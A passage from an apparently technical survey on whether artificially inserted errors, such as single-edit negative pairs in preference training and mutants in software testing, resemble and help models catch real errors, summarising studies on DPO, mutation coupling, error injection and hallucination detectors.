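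The clearest harm to safety came from training models to refuse dangerous requests. Razin and colleagues had each model write two responses to every prompt and labelled refusals as better. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70 percent of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

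Keeping only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked, but keeping more made refusals decline again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

These pairs are a poor match for single-edit negatives. Two refusals are similar in meaning and both acceptable, whereas the paracetamol answers with 500 mg and 2 g doses are similar in wording but far apart in safety. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become less safe even when the preferred response in most of its training pairs is safe.

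### Close wording and close quality

Researchers often describe pairs as "similar" or "small-margin" without separating distance in wording from distance in quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, separate them with the ratio

(σ(r) − ½) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference between the two outputs' scores from a reward model, e is the edit distance in tokens, and p is the absolute difference in log probability under the starting model. A pair gets a high value if its outputs differ a lot in quality but little in other ways.

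Across training sets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality difference alone and −0.51 for edit distance. Edit C changes only the dose but makes the answer dangerous, so by this measure it is close to an ideal negative example. But in Huang and Goyal's main training sets, the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 370 to 542 token edits, so single edits are far outside the range they tested.

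In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided a large preference dataset into three groups by the gap between the two responses' quality ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group, and the models trained on smaller gaps performed worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the better response from each small-gap pair, however, improved the model.

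That makes sense when both answers are good, but it discards the worse one. Applied to Edit C, it would teach the model to write 500 mg but not that 2 g is wrong. Edit A suits this treatment better because its 1 g doses are acceptable.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic doubt about the value of negatives. Performance changed little when the researchers varied the quality of the rejected responses and kept the preferred ones fixed, while better preferred responses consistently helped. They also show that the DPO loss is minimized when each output's original probability is multiplied by (π_w/π_l)^(1/β), up to a constant, where π_w and π_l are the output's probabilities among the preferred and the rejected outputs. If the two groups have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing.

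Single-edit pairs don't have that problem as long as the edit always makes the answer worse, since 2 g doses would then appear only among rejected answers. The derivation also assumes that the two outputs are independent, which is clearly false when one is an edited copy of the other. The experiments by Pan and colleagues are a reason to expect less from negatives in general, but they measured overall performance, not whether a model avoids the particular error it was trained against.

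### Features the edits leave alone

Even if training makes the wrong dose less likely and damages nothing else, the model may have learned to attend only to the dose. The best evidence on this comes from detectors, specifically classifiers trained on counterfactually augmented data. People create this data by slightly editing an example so that its correct label changes, and the classifier trains on both versions.

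Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this can go wrong. Suppose a classifier has to label paracetamol answers as safe or unsafe, and both the size of the dose and the presence of a cold remedy matter. If people change the label only by editing the dose, every answer with a cold remedy appears once as safe and once as unsafe, so a simple classifier gives the remedy no weight. Joshi and He prove, for a linear model, that such incomplete edits can produce a worse classifier than no edits.

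Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding separate contributions from the dose and the remedy. When both answers in a preference pair include the remedy, its contribution cancels, so training on the pair doesn't change the remedy's weight. The reward model would keep whatever it had already learned about the remedy, whereas a classifier in the same position would learn to ignore it. Real reward models don't keep features so separate, so this protection is probably only partial. It also doesn't help a model that had learned nothing about cold remedies beforehand.

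Joshi and He tested the idea on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. They sorted the edits by kind and trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on sets of 1,400 examples. Each edited set was half original examples and half edited versions of them. The table shows percentage accuracy on test examples of each kind.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
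|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same kind of edit and mostly lowered it on the others. After training on insertions, accuracy on negation was 14 points lower than after training on ordinary examples. Phrase replacements transferred better, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of that category.

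The edited data also strengthened a misleading pattern. The people editing it often reversed a sentence's meaning by adding "not", so negation words became a stronger sign of contradiction. On sentences that contained a negation word without contradicting anything, accuracy was 49.6 percent after training on edited data and 57.5 percent after training on ordinary data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), an earlier study of the same task, found that edited examples were no better than the same number of ordinary ones and could make a model less robust.

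### Transfer between kinds of edit

Joshi and He's other experiment had more encouraging results. It used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, and this time only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edited ones. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other kind of edit, by 1.7 to 11.8 points. Training on negation raised accuracy by 8.3 points on insertions but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on replaced words and phrases.

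The ordinary examples may have caused the difference by keeping other features relevant to the label. We can't be sure, because the task also changed. If the ordinary examples were the cause, single-edit negatives would be safer as a small part of a varied training set than as all of it.

More varied edits also helped. On the inference task, Joshi and He added one kind of edit at a time while keeping the total at 1,400 examples, and accuracy on a different collection of sentences rose. Fodeh and colleagues report a similar pattern for models that generate text, which did better when each correct record came with several different faulty versions.

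Training a detector to ignore harmless changes also shows signs of transfer. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. They then applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from RewardBench, most of them unrelated to paraphrasing, such as typing errors, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Each change was meant to preserve the correct ranking. The table shows the reward models' loss of accuracy, in percentage points, under the changes other than paraphrasing, and their accuracy on all the changed pairs.

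| Part of RewardBench | Loss, standard | Loss, with paraphrase training | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, with paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.9 | 8.3 | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 17.1 | 8.9 | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 9.1 | 5.8 | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 21.9 | 16.6 | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training roughly halved the losses on chat and reduced them everywhere else. But learning to ignore a harmless change is different from learning to notice an error. A reward model that gave every response the same score would ignore all harmless changes, but it would be useless because it would also miss every error. In the safety part, the trained model was steadier but less accurate, even on the original pairs, where its accuracy fell from 84.6 to 78.9 percent. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened because their training data contained no safety examples.

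To catch compound failures, a model that has learned to notice each of two errors must also notice their combined effect. Joshi and He sorted their test examples by a single kind of edit, so even their best results show only that learning about one kind of error can help with another.

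## How closely artificial software faults resemble real ones

Trainers can't insert every error a model might make, so they have to hope that the ones they choose represent the rest. Mutation testers similarly hope that tests that catch artificial faults will also catch programmers' real mistakes, and they have checked this against thousands of real bugs.

### Programs that are nearly correct

According to the competent programmer hypothesis, programmers "create programs that are close to being correct" (DeMillo and colleagues). If so, a mutant with one change is a reasonable imitation of a real fault.

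*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Stein, Herbold and colleagues, 2021) points out that the researchers who proposed the hypothesis offered no proof of it. In two early studies, each of a single project, DeMillo and Mathur classed about 20 percent of bugs as simple, while Daran and Thévenod-Fosse classed about 85 percent as simple.

In 2014, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce measured bug fixes in more than 4,000 open-source projects and found that most changed far more code than a typical mutation operator does. Stein and colleagues doubt this result, partly because about 40 percent of the issues that projects label as bugs are requests for improvements or other changes. Fixes also come mixed with unrelated edits. The same problem may affect figures from Google, where Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues examined 1,502 fixes of high-priority bugs for *Does mutation testing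 improve testing practices?* (2021). The median fix touched three files and about 46 lines.

### Rebuilding real bugs from mutations

Stein and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly. They took 471 changed files from 397 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java faults, and searched for a chain of mutations that would turn the corrected version of each file into exactly the faulty version.

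The 11 default operators of Pitest, a popular mutation tool, were enough to rebuild 14 of the 471 files, each with a single mutation. Adding five operators, including one that swaps one name for another, raised the number to 27, or 6 percent, with chains of up to four mutations. The number of files on which the search made no progress fell from 320 to 97. Most partial reconstructions were 50 to 70 percent complete.

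The main obstacle was that many bugs contain a method call or conditional block that the corrected version lacks. The operators couldn't generate this code because no general rule can determine which of all the possible calls to insert and where.

They estimated how many mutations a complete reconstruction would take by doubling the length of the partial chains. By this estimate, four mutations would be enough for 40 percent of the bugs, ten for 60 percent and 20 for 80 percent. They conclude that the competent programmer hypothesis seems to be true, although they accept that a stricter reading would lead to the opposite conclusion.

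The estimate looks optimistic because it assumes that the missing half of a bug takes as many mutations as the half the researchers rebuilt, even though their mutation operators failed to produce the missing half. The researchers also had to leave out some bugs, partly because the changes were too large for their software. Even if the estimate is right, a fault that takes ten mutations is more like a higher-order mutant than a first-order one, and single faults can represent it only if simple and complex faults are coupled.

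### Looking alike and failing alike

A mutant, or artificial fault, can be realistic without exactly copying a real fault. Its code may look like a real mistake (syntactic similarity), or the same tests may catch both (semantic similarity).

Suppose the programmer who wrote the dosage program forgot the two lines that add paracetamol from other products. In one mutant of the correct program, `if other > 0` becomes `if other < 0`. The mutant still contains both lines but never adds anything, because nobody takes a negative amount. The two programs therefore fail on the same inputs, even though their code differs.

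*On the Coupling between Vulnerabilities and LLM-generated Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2024) describes an artificial fault that reproduced a real one. A program that decompressed image files could loop forever because it didn't check for a negative value, and the fix added that check. One mutant of the fixed program replaced `<` with `==` in the check, which disabled it and brought the vulnerability back.

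Ojdanic and colleagues found that syntactic similarity between mutants and real faults (how alike the code looks) doesn't predict semantic similarity (how alike it behaves), according to Gay and Salahirad's *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023).

A fault can be hard to tell from a repair. In *The Inversive Relationship Between Bugs and Patches*, Kim, Park and Yoo (2023) took 3,000 bug fixes from C projects, reversed each one to create a fault, and used a program to group similar changes. At the coarsest level of grouping, 70 percent of the groups contained both fixes and faults. At the finest level, only 7 percent did, mainly because most of those groups held a single change. One fix in JFreeChart, a charting library, replaced `!=` with `==`, which would be a fault in many other places.

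Kim and colleagues also used TBar, a tool for repairing programs, to insert faults into them. It produced 14 percent more matches with real faults than Pitest and 3 percent more than Major, another mutation tool.

### Mutants and real faults in one C program

The most useful evidence compares how many mutants and how many real faults a test suite detects. Andrews, Briand and colleagues (2006) made this comparison in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, using a program from the European Space Agency that describes arrays of antennas. The program had 5,905 lines of C and 34 usable real faults. They ran every tenth mutant and kept the 736 that at least one test detected.

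The researchers assembled suites from a pool of more than 13,000 tests, with different levels of code coverage, which is the share of the program that the tests run. For the suites built to cover blocks of code, the share of mutants (artificial faults) detected explained 91 percent of the variation in the share of real faults detected. The two shares differed by about one percentage point on average.

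An earlier study by the same group compared mutants with faults that people inserted by hand. The mutants behaved much like real faults, but the hand-seeded faults were harder to detect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hand-seeded faults were in different, smaller programs, and the people who prepared them excluded any that seemed too easy or too hard to catch. Still, it suggests that a fault isn't more realistic just because a person chose it.

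One program is too little evidence to settle the question. Namin and Kakarla repeated the work on the same program with another mutation tool and found only a weak correlation.

### Which real faults have a matching mutant

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) worked on a much larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, with 357 real faults and 230,000 mutants from five Java programs. When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The researchers compared the test suite with and without that test. If the new test also killed a mutant that the old suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

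By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Coverage accounts for some of this coupling. When the new test ran code that no earlier test had reached, it killed additional mutants in 94 percent of cases, with an average of 28. When it ran only code that the old suite already covered, it killed additional mutants in 59 percent of cases, with an average of two.

They examined the remaining 95 faults by hand. A stronger version of an existing operator, such as one that deletes `return` statements or swaps two arguments, would have been enough for 25 of them. Another seven needed new operators. The other 63, about 18 percent of all the faults, did not match any obvious operator.

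In 37 of those 63 cases, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to rewrite or modify it. Others involved unnecessary code or a call to a similar but wrong method. In one case, the program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them, which can wrongly give zero when the computer can't represent the product.

The Google study found a similar result. To find out whether mutants would have exposed past bugs, Petrović and colleagues generated nearly 400,000 mutants for 1,502 high-priority bugs. They counted a bug as coupled if at least one mutant survived the tests that existed before the fix but was caught by the tests that came with it. They found that 1,043 of the bugs, or 69 percent, were coupled.

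They then inspected 50 of the uncoupled bugs and found no suitable operator for 23. If that sample is typical, about 14 percent of all the bugs had no suitable mutation operator. Examples of such bugs include subtle changes to configurations and mistakes in higher-level specifications.

These results don't quite show that writing tests for mutants would have prevented the bugs. Both studies checked whether a test that exposes the real fault also kills a mutant, but a developer who writes a test to kill a mutant needs that test to expose the real fault.

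Suppose again that the dosage program lacks the two lines about other products, and that no existing test exceeds the limit. A mutant that always answers "within" survives. A test with four 1 g doses plus 2 g from a cold remedy exposes the real fault and also kills this mutant, so the fault counts as coupled. But a developer could kill the same mutant with five 1 g doses and no cold remedy, without noticing the missing lines.

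*An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) defines a measure that runs in the direction developers need:

CS = Σ min(m(t), f(t)) / Σ m(t)

Here m(t) is the probability that test t detects the mutant, f(t) is the probability that it detects the real fault, and the sums run over all tests. If every probability is 0 or 1, CS is the share of tests that detect the mutant which also detect the real fault. CS is one half for the two tests in the example.

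### Any mutant or a typical mutant

Gay and Salahirad used a stricter standard, calling a mutant strongly coupled only if it made exactly the same tests fail as the real fault, for the same reasons. They applied 31 mutation operators to 144 faults from Defects4J, but only to the lines that the fix had changed, which should make matches more likely.

Of the 32,002 mutants, 9.92 percent were strongly coupled. Another 9.03 percent reproduced the fault's failures but also made other tests fail. About 21 percent didn't compile, 18 percent survived the tests, and 11 percent failed only tests unrelated to the fault. Yet 74 of the 144 faults, or 51 percent, had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

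Garg and colleagues found an even wider gap when they studied 45 security vulnerabilities in Java programs, using mutants from CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. For 32 of the vulnerabilities, at least one mutant made the same tests fail for the same reasons as the vulnerability did. But only 1.17 percent of the killable mutants did so, and 65 percent made only unrelated tests fail. Most of the vulnerabilities had only one test that exposed them, which made this standard easier to meet.

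| Study | What counts as a match | Faults with at least one match | Mutants that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | The test that exposes the fault kills a mutant the old tests missed | 73% of 357 | not given |
| Petrović and colleagues | Only the tests that came with the fix kill the mutant | 69% of 1,502 | not given |
| Gay and Salahirad | The same tests fail for the same reasons, and no others | 51% of 144 | 9.9% |
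| Garg and colleagues | The same tests fail for the same reasons | 71% of 45 | 1.2% of killable mutants |

Separating these two columns removes much of the apparent disagreement between studies. Researchers usually get encouraging results when they check whether any mutant matches a real fault, but discouraging ones when they check whether a typical mutant does.

The two figures are linked because a rare match becomes likely with enough attempts. If 1.17 percent of mutants match and matches occur independently, 100 mutants have a 69 percent chance of including at least one match.

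Gay and Salahirad had an average of 222 mutants per fault. If each mutant had an independent 9.92 percent chance of being strongly coupled to its fault, practically every fault would have had a match. Only half did, so the strongly coupled mutants must be concentrated on certain faults. Adding more mutants of the same kinds would probably produce matches for few of the remaining faults.

### Mutants written by language models

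Language models can write mutants that fixed rules can't produce. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on 851 real bugs. The models' mutants were more varied than the rule-based ones, behaved more like the real bugs, and detected 1.75 times as many of them.

*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced SMART, a method that splits code into sections, finds similar code among 130,000 real bugs and their fixes, and shows these to the model as examples. The models also received extra training on 13,760 mutants that tests for real bugs had killed.

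The table compares SMART with LLMut on 701 bugs from Defects4J. LLMut is an earlier method that shows the model a fixed set of real bugs. In each cell, LLMut's figure comes first. A "bug test" is a test that reveals a real bug.

| Model | Mutants written | Bug tests that kill at least one mutant | Mutants killed by at least one bug test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 3,142 → 22,012 | 25.3% → 92.7% | 45.8% → 40.2% |
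| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,507 → 20,030 | 22.5% → 91.2% | 32.1% → 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7,623 → 19,971 | 44.5% → 93.6% | 36.5% → 43.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 10,501 → 22,574 | 58.9% → 93.9% | 39.8% → 42.1% |

SMART greatly increased the share of bug tests that killed at least one mutant, but the typical mutant became barely more realistic, and with DeepSeek-Coder it became less realistic. Even the standard in the last column is loose, because one shared failing test is enough to meet it.

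Much of the improvement must come from having more mutants, because with LLMut these models often wrote fewer than the prompt requested. But quantity can't explain all of it, because with the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, SMART produced slightly fewer mutants than LLMut, and the share of bug tests that killed at least one mutant still rose from 77.8 to 92.9 percent. Fewer of SMART's mutants were duplicates, and splitting up the code probably spread them more evenly.

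### Test-suite size and code coverage

Studies that correlate mutation scores with real fault detection must also account for test suite size, because larger suites tend to catch more mutants and more faults. If each test caught a random 5 percent of mutants and, independently, a random 5 percent of real faults, a suite of 10 tests would catch about 40 percent of each, and a suite of 50 about 92 percent. The mutation score would predict fault detection very well across suites of different sizes. It would predict nothing among suites of the same size, because killing a mutant would have no connection with finding a fault.

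Papadakis and colleagues found in 2018 that the correlation became weak when they controlled for test suite size. By their measure, fewer than 1 percent of mutants behaved like real faults. This casts some doubt on the close agreement in the European Space Agency program, where the suites covered from 50 to 95 percent of the code and so differed considerably in size. But controlling for size may remove part of a real effect. If developers respond to a surviving mutant by adding a useful test, the suite becomes both better and larger.

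Coverage can mislead in a similar way, since a test can't catch a mutant or a fault in code it never runs. To control for this, Just and colleagues compared automatically generated suites only on mutants in code that both suites ran. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that found the fault still killed significantly more mutants than the suites that missed it, although the suites also differed in size. Mutants also measure something that coverage doesn't. At Meta, Foster and colleagues found that about half of the tests their system generated to kill mutants covered no new lines, even though each caught an artificial fault that all the existing tests had missed.

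Test suite size may matter less when language models write the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, collected 101,123 tests from 11 models. The correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was about 0.03, and they found little evidence that size distorts the other correlations, possibly because most models wrote roughly ten tests per method, so suite sizes varied less than in earlier studies.

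Zhao and colleagues found mutation scores useful for comparing models when the original code was correct. They say mutation analysis doesn't apply when the code may already contain the bug. It requires tests that pass on the original program, which excludes any test that would expose the bug. Single-edit training also depends on a correct original answer. If the "good" answer already recommends 6 g of paracetamol a day, a pair that changes something else will teach the model to prefer an answer that recommends an overdose.

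### Choosing a set of edits

These studies suggest that a varied set of single-edit negatives can work even if most of the edits don't closely resemble real errors, though each edit still has to make the answer worse. Variety probably matters more than the number of edits, since half the faults in Gay and Salahirad's study had no close match among hundreds of mutants.

Selecting only the most realistic kinds of edit could therefore backfire. Gay and Salahirad tried keeping only the operators whose median mutant scored at least 4 out of 10 on their coupling scale. This removed 81 percent of the mutants, but the share of mutants that reproduced all of a fault's failures, with or without causing others, rose only from 19 to about 25 percent. They don't report how many faults lost their only close match.

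Some errors will not be produced by edits, however varied the edits are. In both large studies of real bugs, roughly one in six or seven bugs fitted no operator, often because the programmer had taken the wrong approach. A chatbot can make the same kind of mistake by recommending a safe dose of paracetamol to someone whose headache needs emergency treatment. Changing a number or a phrase in a good answer about paracetamol would not produce that error.

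## Inserted errors and the errors a model makes itself

Training on inserted errors might not help a model catch its own, even when the errors look the same. A trainer can delete the cold remedy from a correct paracetamol calculation, and a model that has lost track of a long conversation may produce the same answer, word for word. Whatever caused the model to omit the remedy may also keep it from detecting the omission.

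### Teaching small models to correct themselves

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of this. This Wu is not the one who worked on *reWordBench*. The idea of injecting errors came from self-driving cars. An earlier group trained a car only on examples of good driving, and it gradually drifted until it straddled the lane boundary, because it had never learned how to get back. The group fixed this by shifting the camera's position during training and teaching the system to steer back into the lane.

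Wu and colleagues tried the equivalent for step-by-step reasoning with three small models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 with about 1 billion each. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20 percent of the solutions contained one to four errors inserted at random steps.

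In one example, the model multiplies 1234 by 5678 and has to add 9,872 and 86,380, which makes 96,252. The altered solution gives 106,252, continues with "Ah! I made a mistake", and then repeats the step correctly. The wrong line was in the model's context during training but didn't count towards the loss, so the model learned to write the admission and the correction without learning to write the error.

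To make the multiplication errors realistic, the researchers studied the mistakes fine-tuned models tended to make and wrote a program that imitated six kinds, such as a wrongly carried digit. They then collected 100 faulty solutions from the models trained on correct solutions. For the first wrong step in each solution, they had the program generate 10,000 errors and looked for an exact match. They found one for 95.3 percent of Qwen's errors, 99.0 percent of Gemma's and 96.0 percent of Llama's. Many matches were common outputs of the program. For 70 percent of Qwen's errors, the program produced the exact wrong line more than 15 percent of the time.

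Despite this close match, training on inserted errors raised accuracy on multiplication by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma.

The researchers checked whether the models could correct errors at all. They cut solutions off immediately after the first error and gave them to the model trained on inserted errors to continue. They counted an error as recognized if the model's next line was the admission, and as corrected if the line after that was right. In the table, "natural errors" are those made by the copy trained on correct solutions.

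| Model and task | Measure | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Recognized | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | Recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | Recognized | 94% | 8% |

On multiplication, Qwen recognized a natural error but failed to correct it in 38 percent of all cases. Wu and colleagues say that in such cases a model almost always repeated the original wrong line, but their figures suggest this was less common. They report that Qwen repeated the error in 25 percent of the cases it failed to correct, which is 15 percent of all cases and less than half of the 38 percent.

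### Why matching the list of errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models learned to correct inserted errors but not the "context-dependent errors" that they tended to make themselves. The coverage test is consistent with this. It shows that the program could produce the same wrong line at a step where the model had gone wrong, but not how often the program put errors at such steps. The program chose steps at random, so many inserted errors must have landed on steps that the model usually got right.

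Suppose a model gets 99 of every 100 steps right and checks each step by calculating it again. It will catch about 99 percent of errors inserted at random, because its own result will differ from the inserted one. If it repeats its own mistakes when it recalculates, it will catch none of them, even though the program that inserts errors might have inserted the same wrong lines elsewhere.

Recalculation can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen still recognized 78 percent of the natural multiplication errors. The Sudoku results are also hard to explain this way. Checking a Sudoku move is easier than finding one, so a model should be better at noticing its own bad moves. Wu and colleagues chose the task for this reason, yet Qwen's recognition rate fell much further on Sudoku than on multiplication. This may partly be because the inserted Sudoku errors were less realistic, since Wu and colleagues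 tested coverage only for multiplication.

They also suggest that a model might learn separate mechanisms for calculating a step and checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. That would explain why it can flag a mistake and then repeat it, but they didn't test the idea. Giving the correction lines more weight in training made little difference, and in most cases neither did adding randomness to the model's choice of words.

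The results of this experiment may not generalize far. The models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were toy problems. The natural errors came from a sibling of the model under test, so they only approximated the errors that model would make itself. The researchers used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples, rather than training on preference pairs. They say their results help explain why reinforcement learning works better for self-correction, but they didn't train any model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

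The scoring also limits what we can learn about compound failures. Wu and colleagues graded only the first error in each solution and the two lines after it. A model that noticed its mistake later got no credit, and we can't tell how well it would have handled a second error.

The Sudoku gains are hard to explain by self-correction, because Qwen recognized only 8 percent of natural errors and its accuracy still rose. Perhaps seeing wrong moves made Qwen less likely to make them. That would be encouraging for single-edit training, which aims mainly to prevent errors, but the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

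*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap between trying to correct an error and succeeding. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses that start off-topic, acknowledge this and then answer the question. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of these and normal responses, leaving the off-topic part out of the loss. Then they pushed the model off-topic by altering its internal activity as it wrote. With more self-correction examples in training, the model tried again more often but did not succeed more often. But the interference continued during the second attempt, so it may have limited the quality of the answer regardless of the training.

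Xu and colleagues achieved more favourable results with inserted errors, reporting gains in mathematics, but they measured final answers rather than self-correction. Their training set also included natural errors, which may have supplied what the inserted ones lacked.

### Detectors trained on artificial factual errors

Inserted errors could prepare a detector better when it judges another model's text, because it may not share that model's blind spots. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) describes an influential way to make such errors for training detectors that check summaries against the original article. A program takes a sentence from the article and negates it, or swaps a name, number or pronoun. In one example, the football coach Guy Luzon becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

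Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested detectors trained on such swaps against the real mistakes of summarization models. They also tried a more natural kind of artificial error, made by having a model paraphrase a correct summary and taking its tenth-best paraphrase. The detectors for CNN/Daily Mail summaries were consistently more than 90 percent accurate on new artificial errors made the same way. The table shows the range of accuracy on real summaries from two news collections, where guessing would score 50 percent.

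| Errors used for training | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps and negations | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| Errors that people marked in real XSum summaries | at most 56% | 66–79% |

CNN/Daily Mail summaries stay close to the article's wording, while each XSum summary condenses a whole article into one sentence. On XSum, 60 percent of the errors made by BART, a leading summarization model at the time, introduced information that wasn't in the article. Swapping in another name from the same article can't reproduce this kind of error.

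The last row of the table shows that natural errors don't always transfer either. About 2,000 hand-marked examples from XSum were far more useful on XSum than tens of thousands of artificial ones, but they were nearly useless on CNN/Daily Mail, where the artificial errors did much better. Training errors helped when they were of the same kind as the errors in the test, whether they were natural or artificial.

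### Successful transfer to real errors

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) report one of the clearest successes. They wanted to detect false claims in reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks a comparison it contains. They drew up a classification of such errors with 265 entries and had a language model alter sentences in human-written reviews to introduce them. Another check discarded alterations that left the meaning unchanged, which are this dataset's version of equivalent mutants.

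A Qwen3-32B detector trained on altered reviews from one conference was tested on 1,161 unaltered reviews from another. It found all 20 genuine errors that annotators had identified, with a false positive rate of 22.1 percent. If that rate is per review, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 reviews, and only about one in 14 flagged reviews contained a real error. With so few real errors, the true detection rate could be as low as 83 percent.

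The variety of the edits probably helped, although Lin and colleagues didn't compare their classification with a narrower one. They acknowledge that natural errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning, which are hard to simulate by editing a sentence. The 20 errors in the test may have included few of these.

Detectors of false details in restored images transfer more modestly from artificial errors to real ones. *HalluGen* (2025) tested a small neural network trained only on artificial errors and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random faulty image as more suspicious than a random sound one. The AUC was 0.91 for artificial details that contradicted the original measurement and 0.77 for those consistent with it. On the real outputs of restoration models it was 0.73, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing and not far below the score on the harder artificial errors.

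These successes can't be ranked against the failures by score. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium* that a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, since benchmarks differ in where their errors come from, how finely they label them and how they count a detection.

### When real errors are rare

A further obstacle is that a model trained to find inserted errors can do much worse on real ones. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a model to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable. Half its training examples were correct functions and half were copies with an inserted bug. The model was almost perfect on new inserted bugs. When the researchers replaced these with real bugs from GitHub, recall fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. When they also added a realistic amount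 of correct code, precision fell to 3 percent.

The loss of recall means that real bugs differed from inserted ones. The final loss of precision occurred because most code is correct. By one estimate, there is about one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. A detector that caught every bug and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of correct programs would raise about 20 false alarms for each real bug.

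*SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports that fine-tuned detectors tend to reproduce the error rate of their training data. One detector, trained on a dataset in which 96 percent of examples contained unsupported claims, predicted too many errors in material where they were rare. Another, trained mostly on examples with low error rates, predicted too few. Single-edit training also uses an artificial error rate, because half the outputs in the pairs are bad by design. That wouldn't affect a reward model that only ranks two answers, but it could affect a developer who uses the model's score to decide which answers to block.

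He et al. got better results by training a bug detector in two phases. They trained it first on roughly 150,000 functions and copies of them with inserted bugs, then on a few hundred real bugs hidden among tens of thousands of correct functions. The detector performed worse when they left out either phase or mixed the two. In the first phase, it sometimes had difficulty distinguishing a function from its nearly identical copy, so they added a term to the loss that pushed the model's internal representations of the two apart.

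*CECOR* (2026) follows a similar sequence to train models that correct false claims. It begins with supervised training on artificial errors, then uses reinforcement learning on incorrect claims from fact-checking datasets. Inserted errors seem to work best as preparation, with the model learning from them what an error looks like before it learns where to look from a smaller number of real ones.

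Collections of real errors are an imperfect standard too, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes two test sets for models that criticize code written by ChatGPT. One contains bugs that contractors inserted, and the other contains natural bugs that a rater had spotted. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch. A critic that did well only on the natural set might still miss the errors that raters overlook.

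### Coding agents and accidental bugs

Coding agents allow a fairer comparison because researchers can train the same model to repair bugs from different sources and then test it on real problems. A common test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues checked by people. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) inserted bugs into Python projects in several ways and had a model repair them. They then trained a weaker, 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs from each source.

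| Source of the bug | Issues solved after training |
|---|---|
| A language model deliberately altered a function | 5.7% (± 1.5) |
| A program made random rule-based changes | 8.6% (± 1.8) |
| A language model rewrote a function from its description | 8.8% (± 1.7) |
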